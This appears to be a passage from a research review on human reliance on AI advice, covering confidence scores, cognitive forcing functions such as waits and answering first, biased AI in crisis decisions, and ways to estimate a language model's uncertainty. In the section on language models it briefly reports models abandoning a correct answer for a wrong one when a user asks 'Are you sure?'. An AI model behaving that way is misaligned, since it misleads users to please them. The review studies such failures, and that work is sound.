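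After 20 practice cases, participants judged 40 more. For each case, they made their own prediction, saw whatever information their condition allowed, chose between their own answer and the AI's, and then learned the right answer. The researchers drew eight cases from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so low-confidence cases were much more common than usual. This lowered the AI's accuracy from about 84% to 75%. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time.

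The confidence scores changed which advice people took. Without them, participants chose the AI's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. With them, participants chose it much more often when confidence was above 80% and seemingly a little less often when it was below 60% (p < 0.001 for the difference in pattern). Overall, they relied on the AI more when they saw its scores (p = 0.035).

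Final accuracy didn't significantly improve. Participants were on average less accurate than the AI in every confidence band, including the lowest, where the AI was only slightly better than chance. In the formula above, c was larger than h(c) throughout, so they would have done best to follow the AI every time. When its confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it anyway, so showing them the score could change few answers. Knowing the person's marital status didn't noticeably help participants either, perhaps because that attribute added little. The AI was still 83% accurate on ordinary cases without it.

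The experiment had 36 people on each side of the main comparison, so it could have missed a modest gain. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) did find in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* that people made better decisions with calibrated uncertainty information than with the AI's predictions alone. Bansal and colleagues' beer-review result also suggests that a gain is possible when people are about as good as the AI, but every group that got advice also got a confidence score, so the score may not have caused the gain.

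People who are better than the AI in some cases also need to recognise those cases. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, showed this in a card game with 703 participants. A computer picked a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the picked card, saw the AI's probability that it was red, and could then change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design, with half of the piles at each score having more red cards than the score implied and half having fewer.

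For one group, the researchers skewed the 21 visible cards so that piles with more red than the score implied looked blacker than they were, and piles with less red looked redder. Participants' own impressions then misled them in the cases where they could have corrected the AI. Other groups saw a fair sample or one skewed in the helpful direction. Among participants who started with the worse guess, those in these other groups ended up with the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the misled group. Adjusting the AI's scores to fit the misled participants' own confidence helped by only about 2 points.

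### How people read the numbers

People may also misread a score or ignore it. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether each of 15 photographs showed skin cancer or a harmless mole. The AI classified 12 of the photographs correctly, and participants were right 53% of the time before they saw its advice. One group saw no score, another saw the raw score and a third saw a corrected score. A fourth group saw the corrected score as a frequency, for example that the AI would label 72 of 100 similar images benign and that 51 of those 72 would be benign.

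Among people who had first disagreed with the AI, only those who saw the frequencies switched to its answer more often when its confidence was higher. The frequency sentence also contained a lower number, 51 instead of 72, so the format may not explain the whole effect. But a frequency sentence also worked in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

None of the formats reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong and people had started with the right answer, they switched to the wrong one in 8 of 18 cases without a score, 12 of 24 with the raw score, 14 of 23 with the corrected score and 12 of 21 with frequencies. These numbers are too small to rule out a real difference, but there is no sign of a benefit. A score can fail even when people read it properly. In one case, 86% of participants had recognised a cancer, but the AI labelled it benign with a raw score of 94%, which gave anyone who trusted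 the score a good reason to give up the right answer.

Nizri and colleagues adjusted confidence scores to account for how people interpret them. They used prospect theory, a theory of decisions under risk in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the setting they chose for American participants, the theory predicts that people act on a stated 90% as if it were about 79%. The researchers therefore raised high scores and lowered low ones before showing them. In tasks about rain and loans, people's decisions followed the AI's predictions more closely with this change, whereas calibration alone was not enough. This doesn't show that the decisions were better, since someone can follow a rain forecast closely and still cancel outdoor plans too often.

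It is also unclear whether this is the right correction. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people watch moving coloured dots for one second, see an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, and judge whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's score could help. The researchers described how people read the score with the equation

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of the score

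where the log-odds of p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), b is a person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to the score. Before any learning, the average estimates were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. With these values, people treat a score of 50% as about 65% and a score of 20% as about 41%, but take 90% almost at face value. Raising high scores would then make people too trusting. The estimates varied widely between people, so one correction is unlikely to suit everyone.

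### What badly calibrated scores do

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's confidence scores without changing its accuracy. In their first experiment, 126 people judged which of three American cities a photograph showed. The AI's accuracy was always 70%, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The paper's "misuse" and "disuse" rates measure overreliance and underreliance.

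| Average score | Adoption of advice | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

People adopted more advice when the scores were higher, although the advice was no better. Scores that were too high increased overreliance, and scores that were too low increased underreliance. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that its scores were too high. That isn't surprising, since they had practised on only ten photographs and weren't told the right answers. Even with the answers, the difference between 70% and 80% accuracy would have been just one photograph.

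In a second experiment, the researchers told people if the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback during practice. This time, 74% noticed the overconfidence. Misuse fell from 41.3% to 31.6%, but disuse rose from 73.2% to 80.4%, and accuracy didn't significantly improve. People had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found a larger difference in an experiment where 184 people solved logic puzzles with advice labelled high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 points when right advice was labelled high or wrong advice low, but by only 2 points when those labels were reversed. By the paper's figures, people who started with the right answer gave it up roughly 30% of the time when the wrong advice was labelled high, and about 12% when it was labelled low.

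The paper uses "calibrated" more strictly than usual to describe the helpful labels. An AI that is calibrated in the usual sense is still wrong in one of every five cases where its score is 80%, but each of those cases would count as miscalibrated here. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to what people would get from a score that always separates right advice from wrong than to what they can expect from a score that is calibrated in the usual sense. The labels also belonged to different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty.

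With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for a misleading score. Li and Steyvers told participants after each of 50 trials whether they had judged the AI correctly. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that a high score meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to adapt. Learning was unusually easy because an ideal observer could have used the scores to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. Participants also got immediate feedback, whereas a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or may never find out.

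### What a score needs in order to work

A score can help only if it is calibrated, varies between cases, makes sense to the people who see it, and they have a better option than following the classifier when the score is low. A hospital could check most of this before adopting the scores. It could use old cases with known outcomes to test whether the scores vary enough to be useful and whether they are calibrated for its own patients, who may differ from those the developers used. A short trial could show whether doctors' decisions change with the score.

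The hospital would also need to know how often its doctors are right without the AI's help in cases where the AI's score is low. It can't learn this from overall accuracy, and few of the experiments would have looked promising by this test. But if a low score leads to a biopsy or a second opinion, rather than to the doctor's own judgement, it can be valuable even when the AI is more accurate than the doctor at every level of confidence.

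## Do cognitive forcing functions reduce overreliance on a classifier?

Explanations and confidence scores help only if people stop to use them, and cognitive forcing functions are meant to make people do that. In the best-known experiment, forcing functions made people follow a classifier's wrong advice less often. They also seem to have made people slightly less accurate when the advice was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Later experiments have had mixed results.

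### Checklists and time-outs in medicine

The idea of cognitive forcing comes from research on misdiagnosis. Doctors often know enough to make the right diagnosis but still get it wrong, because they rely on a misleading first impression or put the information together badly. In a 2003 paper, the emergency physician Pat Croskerry described "cognitive forcing strategies", which are deliberate steps that make a doctor think again when intuition tends to fail. For example, a doctor might make it a rule to look for a second fracture after finding one on an X-ray.

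Buçinca and colleagues distinguish cognitive forcing functions, which are applied when a doctor makes a decision, from teaching doctors about biases in advance. A forcing function can be a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" in which the doctor pauses to reconsider, or a request to rule out an alternative explicitly. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies suggesting that forcing functions improve diagnosis more than teaching does.

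The medical evidence is less encouraging. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes mixed success. A mnemonic checklist improved medical students' decisions in written cases. In a randomised trial by Jenkins, mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors and how to avoid them made fewer mistakes in cases about bipolar disorder in children. But Sherbino found that training medical students to use cognitive forcing strategies did not reduce their errors in computer-based cases. In another study, trainee doctors said they knew more about these strategies after a course, which doesn't show they made better diagnoses.

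Most of these studies used invented cases, as research on doctors' thinking generally does, according to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*. Many also tested training, which works only if doctors remember to use the strategy. A computer program can impose a pause every time, so cognitive forcing might work better with AI advice than it did in medical schools.

### The meal experiment

To find out, Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Participants chose which ingredient to replace from a list of about ten, then chose its substitute from another list of about ten. Someone who guessed would choose the right ingredient to replace about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

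The simulated AI was wrong in a quarter of cases. Each time, it overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the next highest, which was always a low-carbohydrate food. If it missed the rice, it might suggest replacing the carrots. The interface listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so people could catch the error by comparing the list with the photograph. The AI also suggested four replacements and explained each one by estimating how much it would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

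The experiment compared six designs.

| Category | Design | What participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | The photograph and the two lists |
| Without forcing | Explanation | The AI's suggestion and explanation straight away |
| Without forcing | Uncertainty | The same, plus a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure |
| Forcing | On demand | A button that revealed the suggestion and explanation |
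| Forcing | Update | No advice until they had answered, then the suggestion and explanation, with a chance to change their answer |
| Forcing | Wait | A message that the AI was processing the image, then the suggestion and explanation after 30 seconds |

Each forcing design had some support from earlier work. People sometimes resist unrequested advice that contradicts their own idea, which is a reason to let them request it. They can also become anchored on advice they see too early and adjust too little from it. In a study by Green and Chen, people made better decisions when they first decided without help. As for the wait, the researchers expected people to use the time to form a hypothesis and then check whether the AI's explanation supported it.

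The researchers recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They excluded 49 who kept removing ingredients that weren't on the plate, and 12 who had seen only exploratory designs left out of the paper. The remaining 199 people each completed two blocks of questions, with a different design in each block. Each block had one practice question and 12 that counted, and the AI was wrong on three of those 12. Participants received $2.50, and the best performer in each batch earned another $3. Most of them therefore earned nothing extra by checking carefully, and Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze studies suggest that people follow wrong advice less often when a right answer pays more.

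All five designs with an AI included explanations, so the experiment measured the effect of adding cognitive forcing to advice that comes with an explanation. It did not test forcing with recommendations alone.

### When the AI was wrong

The clearest results are for the choice of which ingredient to remove, since this is where the AI made its errors.

| Outcome when the AI was wrong | Without forcing | With forcing | No AI |
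|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Made a different mistake | 27% | 26% | – |

Cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003) and raised the share of correct answers by 19 points (p < 0.0001). The share of other mistakes hardly changed, so the functions do not seem to have replaced one kind of mistake with another.

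Even with forcing, people did much worse on these questions than those who had no AI. One of the three forcing designs asked people to answer before they saw any advice. At that point they were in the same position as those without an AI, so about 49% of their first answers should have been right. If their final accuracy was close to the 27% average for all three designs, they changed at least 22 of every 49 right answers, or about 45%, to wrong ones after seeing the AI's wrong suggestion, even though they had already thought about the question themselves.

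The results were weaker for the full decision, which required both the right ingredient and its best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully right answers from 3% to 9%, compared with 18% without an AI. Overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These overreliance figures are lower than those for the ingredient alone because people counted as overrelying only if they also followed the AI's choice of replacement. Someone who removed the carrots as the AI suggested, but chose their own substitute, was counted as making an ordinary mistake. The ingredient choice is therefore the better test of whether people noticed the AI's error, though noticing it made little difference to the final meal.

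The paper found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, but the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference between, say, waiting and answering first, because only about 44 people used each design. This estimate comes from the analysis of wrong suggestions, which covers 663 decisions across five designs, with three decisions per person in each block.

### What forcing cost when the AI was right

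Over all questions, people chose the right ingredient 56% of the time without forcing and 57% with it. If forcing greatly improved accuracy when the AI was wrong but hardly changed it overall, people must have done worse when the AI was right. The paper doesn't give that figure, but it follows from the others. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so

accuracy when the AI was right = (overall accuracy − 0.25 × accuracy when the AI was wrong) ÷ 0.75

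| | Overall | AI wrong | AI right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Without forcing | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| With forcing | 57% | 27% | 67% |

Forcing therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right. Rounding in the published figures alone means the drop could be anywhere from about 3 to 7 points, and some or all of it may be due to chance. The estimate is similar for the full decision, where overall accuracy was 35% without forcing and 33% with it. This implies a fall from about 46% to 41% when the AI was right.

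In 100 decisions about which ingredient to remove, forcing would produce 4.75 more right answers on the 25 questions where the AI was wrong (0.19 × 25) and 3.75 fewer on the other 75 (0.05 × 75), a net gain of one right answer. If the forcing function is a 30-second wait, that gain requires 50 minutes of waiting across the 100 decisions.

There is some evidence that forcing helped people tell good advice from bad, and didn't just make them ignore the AI more often. Suppose that people under forcing behaved like the no-AI group on some randomly chosen questions and like the group without forcing on the rest. To raise accuracy from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong, they would have to ignore it on about 46% of questions (a 19-point rise out of the 41-point gap between those two groups). Ignoring it equally often when it was right would have lowered their accuracy from 72% to about 57%, but it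 fell only to 67%. People therefore seem to have been more willing to reject the suggestions that were wrong, though this is a rough calculation from group averages.

Even so, the balance depends on how accurate the AI is, as in the break-even example at the start. If the gain of 19 points and the cost of 5 points stayed the same, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than 79% of the time (19 ÷ 24). With an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy by 2.6 points:

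0.10 × 19 − 0.90 × 5 = −2.6

The gain and the loss would probably change with a different AI, since people respond to how often it is wrong. But a designer can't assume that a forcing function whose gain and loss roughly cancel out with a 75% accurate AI will help with a much more accurate one.

This is a good reason to force people to think only in some cases. Buçinca and colleagues propose using these designs in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, taking the AI's uncertainty into account. Suppose an AI has calibrated scores of 95% on half its cases and 55% on the rest, so it is right 75% of the time. With the same gain and loss as before, forcing people to think in every case improves accuracy by one percentage point. Forcing them to think only when the score is 55% improves accuracy by 5.8 points in those cases, or 2.9 points overall, and interrupts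 people half as often. Because the system uses the confidence score to choose when to interrupt, the score can help even people who would misread or ignore it.

### Would people put up with it?

A forcing function makes a system slower to use, so people may avoid it. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to like the more effective designs less. After each block, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

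| Statement | No AI | Without forcing | With forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| They trusted its suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| The task was difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

People found the forcing designs significantly more complex. They also liked and trusted them less, but those differences were not significant. They found the task no more difficult with forcing than without it, and they preferred the forcing designs to having no AI. These averages do not suggest strong dislike, although Buçinca says in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM) that participants disliked the interventions.

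The paper's main evidence for a trade-off is a set of correlations. People who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong, and people who found the task harder were better at finding the right ingredient in those cases. This fits the idea that effective designs are unpleasant because they take effort. But catching errors could also lower people's opinion of an AI. Someone who notices that the AI has overlooked a plate of rice has a good reason to trust it less, whatever the interface looks like. That loss of trust would not be a fault in the design that helped them notice.

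Ratings from a 15-minute paid task also poorly predict how people would use a tool they could switch off. An expert interviewed by Communications of the ACM expects consumers to abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort improves their decisions, but expects professionals in fields such as healthcare and law to be more willing to accept delays. This is plausible, but the meal experiment can't test it because participants had to finish the task to get paid.

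Acceptance also matters because a forcing function is easy to get around. People can type any answer to get to the AI's suggestion, or look at their phone while they wait. Even if a hospital requires its doctors to use a system with a built-in pause, it can't make them think during the pause.

### Do only people who like thinking benefit?

Cognitive forcing functions might mostly help people who enjoy thinking. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants in the meal experiment four questions about their need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy thinking, and split them into two groups at the median score. They describe this as a check for inequality, since people with a high need for cognition already did better at the task. Across the designs with an AI, the high group found the right ingredient 67% of the time, compared with 44% for the low group.

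| Outcome when the AI was wrong | High, without forcing | High, with forcing | Low, without forcing | Low, with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong suggestion | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Made a different mistake | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Got the full decision right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

The paper concludes that cognitive forcing functions helped people with a high need for cognition more. Their overreliance fell significantly, and they made significantly more fully correct decisions. Neither improvement was significant in the other group. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites this result as a reason to consider need for cognition when adapting an AI's support to its user.

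The evidence for a difference is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Both groups became better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points, and both gains were significant. Overreliance fell by 20 points in one group and 13 in the other, but the second group started from a lower level, so the relative reduction was about 26% in both. The researchers tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the effects differ. They would have needed to test the difference between the two effects directly.

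Surprisingly, people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often than people who enjoy it less did, both with and without forcing. The second group was no better at finding the right ingredient and made more mistakes of their own, perhaps because some of them weren't paying much attention to either the AI or the meal. A low rate of overreliance can therefore be a sign of carelessness, which is another reason to measure correct answers as well.

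People with a high need for cognition rated the forcing designs lower than the other designs for trust (3.56 compared with 3.89) and liking (3.44 compared with 3.75). Among people with a low need for cognition, ratings didn't differ significantly between the designs. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who are less inclined to think might both accept and benefit from stricter designs.

A later paper gives some support to the idea that need for cognition matters. In the short article *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) writes that his own team found similar effects of this trait.

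### Showing only part of the solution

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong's team tested a milder kind of forcing, the partial explanation, which shows only part of the AI's solution instead of delaying it. The person has to work out the rest. This is meant to help people notice a mistake as they try to complete the solution, while still giving them some help from the AI.

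According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), people relied on wrong answers less often with partial explanations than with no explanation, and even less often when shown the complete solution. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument that explanations help by making answers easier to check. When part of the solution is missing, people have to do more work to tell whether the AI is wrong, and the error may be in the part they can't see.

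The result fits poorly with the idea that people mainly need a push to think. It suggests that withholding useful information can do more harm than the extra thinking does good, at least when the full explanation lets people verify the answer. In the meal experiment, every forcing design let people see the whole explanation, although the on-demand group had to click a button for it. Making people wait or answer first therefore seems safer than hiding part of the evidence, although nobody appears to have compared these approaches on the same task.

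### A failure in psychiatric decisions

In 2023, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* noted that researchers had not explored how cognitive forcing would affect psychiatric decisions. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) have since tested this in a study of mental health emergencies (*Scientific Reports*). According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence with advice from a biased AI, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the AI's bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

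Forcing might fail here for several reasons, even though it helped with the meals. People could see the AI's error about a meal by looking at the plate. By contrast, a biased AI may give advice that looks reasonable in each case, and only someone who compares many cases would notice that one group gets harsher recommendations than another. Thinking harder about a single case will not reveal this pattern. Some people may also share the AI's bias, in which case thinking for themselves would not remove it.

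An earlier experiment on a similar problem counts against that last explanation. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men, so medical expertise did not protect the clinicians.

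Changing the form of the advice did help. When the AI only flagged something about the case, without recommending an action, people's decisions remained unbiased. With no recommendation to accept, people have to make the decision themselves, though this isn't a forcing function in the usual sense because it doesn't interrupt them.

However, the flags may have worked because people gave them little weight. This helps when the advice is biased, but it could lead to worse decisions when the AI is right and the person is wrong. A full test would need to include cases where people decide poorly on their own and good advice could help. The null result for forcing comes from a single experiment, so it does not show that forcing can never help with biased advice. But it does make it risky to assume that a method that worked with photographs of food will work in an emergency service.

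### Does it matter who answers first?

Many organisations could cheaply adopt one kind of forcing function by asking staff to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The main worry is that people will then stick to their first answer and reject good advice. In *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, de Brito Duarte and Campos argue more generally that remedies such as forcing functions may reduce some biases while making others worse. For instance, asking for an answer first might stop people from anchoring on the AI's answer but lead them to anchor on their own.

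A randomised experiment with trainee teachers suggests that this need not happen. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, participants read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a rationale for it. One group judged each scenario before seeing the AI's recommendation and another saw the recommendation first. The researchers scored the answers against experts' answers.

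Judging before seeing the AI's recommendation helped mainly when the recommendation was wrong. People who judged first were less likely to repeat the misleading advice in their plan or rationale. Misleading advice made people who saw the recommendation first less accurate than people without an AI. When the recommendation was right, both groups did better than people without an AI, so those who had already committed to an answer could still benefit from good advice.

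The comparison with the no-AI group is less reliable than the one between the two orders, because the no-AI group did not review their answers in the same way. The experiment also doesn't show why judging first helped. Participants may have understood the scenario better after working on it, their own plan may have given them something to compare with the AI's, or they may have been reluctant to change their minds. Reluctance would be a poor reason to expect the method to work elsewhere, but it doesn't fit well with how much people gained from correct advice.

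Trainee teachers are closer to professionals than low-paid online workers are, but they have less experience. An experienced professional's first answer will more often be right, so it is more useful to record it before the AI can influence it. Experience may also make professionals more attached to their first answers. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

### Is it informative that interrupting people helps?

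Some researchers find it unsurprising that people make better decisions when something makes them stop and think. In a post on a statistics blog, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman says such results disappoint her, and wonders whether interrupting people is all it takes. If it is, then people weren't paying attention in the first place, and a cleverer remedy may add little. She adds that simple forcing results can hide important differences in why people are thoughtless and how they respond to interruptions. She thinks the harder cases are those where people think carefully but start from mistaken beliefs or intuitions.

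Hullman accepts that a simple pause may have a large effect compared with other remedies. When it does, she thinks researchers should say so instead of crediting an elaborate explanation or chart that also happened to interrupt people. A comment under the post, apparently her own, suggests using a plain interruption as a baseline when testing more complicated remedies, because its effect shows how much attention alone can achieve.

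Many of the experiments on explanations would benefit from adding a condition in which people wait but get no explanation. Suppose an explanation lowers overreliance from 60% to 45%. The information in it may have helped people find errors, or they may have just spent longer looking at the case because there was more to read. If a 30-second wait without an explanation also lowers overreliance to 45%, the information probably has little effect. If the wait lowers it only to 57%, most of the benefit must come from something other than the extra time. Most experiments compare explanations with advice alone, which can't separate these possibilities.

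Buçinca and colleagues raise a related problem with how researchers evaluate explanations. Some experiments ask people to predict an AI's recommendation rather than make a decision with its help. People have to study the explanation to make the prediction, so the task itself acts as a strong forcing function. An explanation that does well in such an experiment may do much worse when people can ignore it.

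The results also resolve part of the doubt. In the meal experiment, people who were interrupted still followed 48% of the wrong suggestions and did much worse than people without an AI. Interrupting people did not help at all in the psychiatric experiment. Most of the problem therefore remained, and it may well lie in the cases that Hullman considers harder, such as when someone thinks about the advice and decides that the AI probably knows better.

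Another commenter replies that an interruption is less trivial than it sounds, because people seldom interrupt themselves. He recalls driving 45 minutes to work and realising in the car park that he had paid no attention to the journey. Knowing that it helps to stop and think is little use to someone in that state, so a system that makes them do it has some value.

The meal experiment doesn't show whether a cognitive forcing function would keep working over time, because participants used each design for only 13 questions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that in computer security, people get used to repeated warnings and respond to them less, although changing how the warnings look can slow this down. Similarly, a radiologist who sees the same pause before every scan might start thinking about other things during it within a week.

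## What changes when the AI writes text instead of choosing a label?

The experiments with meals, mazes and reviews all used an AI that picks one option from a list. Given a photograph of a mole, such an AI might answer "benign, 90%". A language model may instead write four paragraphs on what the mole probably is, which changes to watch for, how soon to see a doctor and what the doctor is likely to do, and parts of this may be right and others wrong. Researchers developed most remedies for overreliance using advice like "benign, 90%", and it isn't obvious that they also work for four paragraphs of text.

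### What the classifier experiments take for granted

| Assumption | What becomes of it with a language model |
|---|---|
| The AI gives one discrete answer | An answer may contain many claims, and the same question can produce a different answer next time |
| One probability describes the advice, and developers can calibrate it | Each claim has its own chance of being wrong |
| Software computes the explanation separately from the answer | The same model writes both, so the explanation can contain new errors |
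| People can quickly give their own answer first | Doing the task first may take an hour |
| The advice is clearly right or wrong | It may be partly right, or nobody may have a correct answer to compare it with |

Buçinca and colleagues could show every participant the same wrong suggestion about the same plate of food. Researchers have less control over a chatbot, because its answers depend on chance and on how people talk to it. Passi and colleagues describe language models that apologise and replace a right answer with a wrong one when a user asks "Are you sure?". They also cite a study in which answers were less accurate when users sounded certain in their questions. Two people in the same experiment may therefore get different advice, and a careful person who questions the AI may get worse advice than someone who accepts its first answer.

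Explanations change too. The words highlighted in a film review come from a calculation about the classifier, whereas a language model's reasons are themselves generated text and may or may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Either way, the reader now has to check the reasons as well as the answer.

Answering first was easy in the meal experiment, where people only had to choose from lists. Someone who wants a summary of a long article can't answer first without writing the summary, which leaves little for the AI to do. They could write a rough outline, but then it's hard to tell whether they changed their mind. Schemmer and colleagues calculate their ratios (RAIR and RSR) by counting switches between a first and a final answer, but a final text may combine parts of the person's outline and the AI's summary.

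Overreliance is harder to define when an answer isn't clearly right or wrong. Someone who accepts an answer with nine right claims and one wrong one has followed good advice nine times and bad advice once, but rejecting the whole answer to avoid the error would mean losing nine useful facts. Passi and colleagues conclude that judging reliance by outcomes doesn't work for generative AI, and that Fok and Weld's strategy-graded reliance may suit it better. But people can choose a sensible strategy only if they know what a model is good at, and the same model may be reliable about grammar but not about train times.

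### One score for ten claims

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is

0.95^10 = 0.60

A label of "60% likely to be entirely right" would be perfectly calibrated but not very useful, because it doesn't show which claims might be wrong. The answer contains only 0.5 wrong claims on average, and when it contains any, it contains exactly one in nearly four cases out of five.

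Another answer could have the same 60% label because nine of its claims are certain and the tenth is 60% likely to be right. A reader who knew this could check that one claim and be sure of the whole answer. In the original example, where each claim is 95% likely to be right, checking one claim and correcting it if necessary raises the chance that everything is right only from 60% to 63% (0.95^9). A single score can't show that the two answers need very different amounts of checking.

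Errors in real answers are often related. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, employer and date of death wrong together. If an answer has ten claims that are each 95% likely to be right, the chance that the whole answer is right can be anything from 50%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 95%, if they always do. A developer who knew the accuracy of every claim would still need to know how the errors are related to work out the overall score.

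Checking everything is rarely worthwhile. By the rule from the maze studies, checking a claim that is 95% likely to be right is worthwhile only if the effort is less than 5% of the value of a right claim. If each check takes two minutes, a reader spends 20 minutes on the ten claims and finds half an error on average. Passi and colleagues note that people often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy instead. An uncertainty expression could help much more if it pointed to the doubtful claims, but developers first need to get that information from the model.

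### Three ways to estimate a language model's uncertainty

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one of the likelier ones. The simplest measure of uncertainty uses these probabilities. For a text of n tokens, the probability of the exact wording is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the text gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 90% each give a product of about 35%. Researchers often correct for length by taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens, which here brings it back to 90%.

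Either way, the result measures how likely the model is to use this wording, not how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and writes "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" 20% of the time. No wording has a probability above 50%, even though the model always gives the same answer.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, ran into this problem when they counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. On 22,267 factual questions, an early version of the model Mistral 7B made 186 of these confident errors. After a round of training it made only 13, but it had also started to answer in full sentences. Ordinary words such as "The" and "official" have many likely alternatives, so including them lowered the average probability. The researchers found no sign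 that the model had become more cautious.

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number or in words. This works with any chatbot, including those whose makers don't reveal token probabilities. However, the stated number is generated text like the rest of the answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that it may partly reflect how the model follows instructions or how the researcher phrased the request. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Many models stated 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options, even though some of them were right much more often.

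Different readers take words such as "probably" to mean different probabilities. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore represent a hedged sentence by a range of perceived probabilities instead of one number. Their software estimates this range, corrects its average using answers known to be right or wrong, and rewrites the sentence with a hedge that fits the corrected range. This improved calibration by up to 58%. Language models stood in for human readers in judging how confident each hedge sounded, so the result doesn't show that people would read the new sentences correctly.

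The third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the best-known version. It samples about ten answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then computes the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

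entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is each group's share of the answers. For example, suppose ten answers to a question about which protein a cancer drug targets split into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Nats are the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers agreed, the entropy would be 0 nats, and if they all differed, it would be 2.30. This counting version doesn't need token probabilities, but the main version uses them to weight the groups when they are available.

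Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on questions about trivia, biology and arithmetic with six models. They used the AUROC to measure how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Entropy over meanings reached 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true and using the probability of "True".

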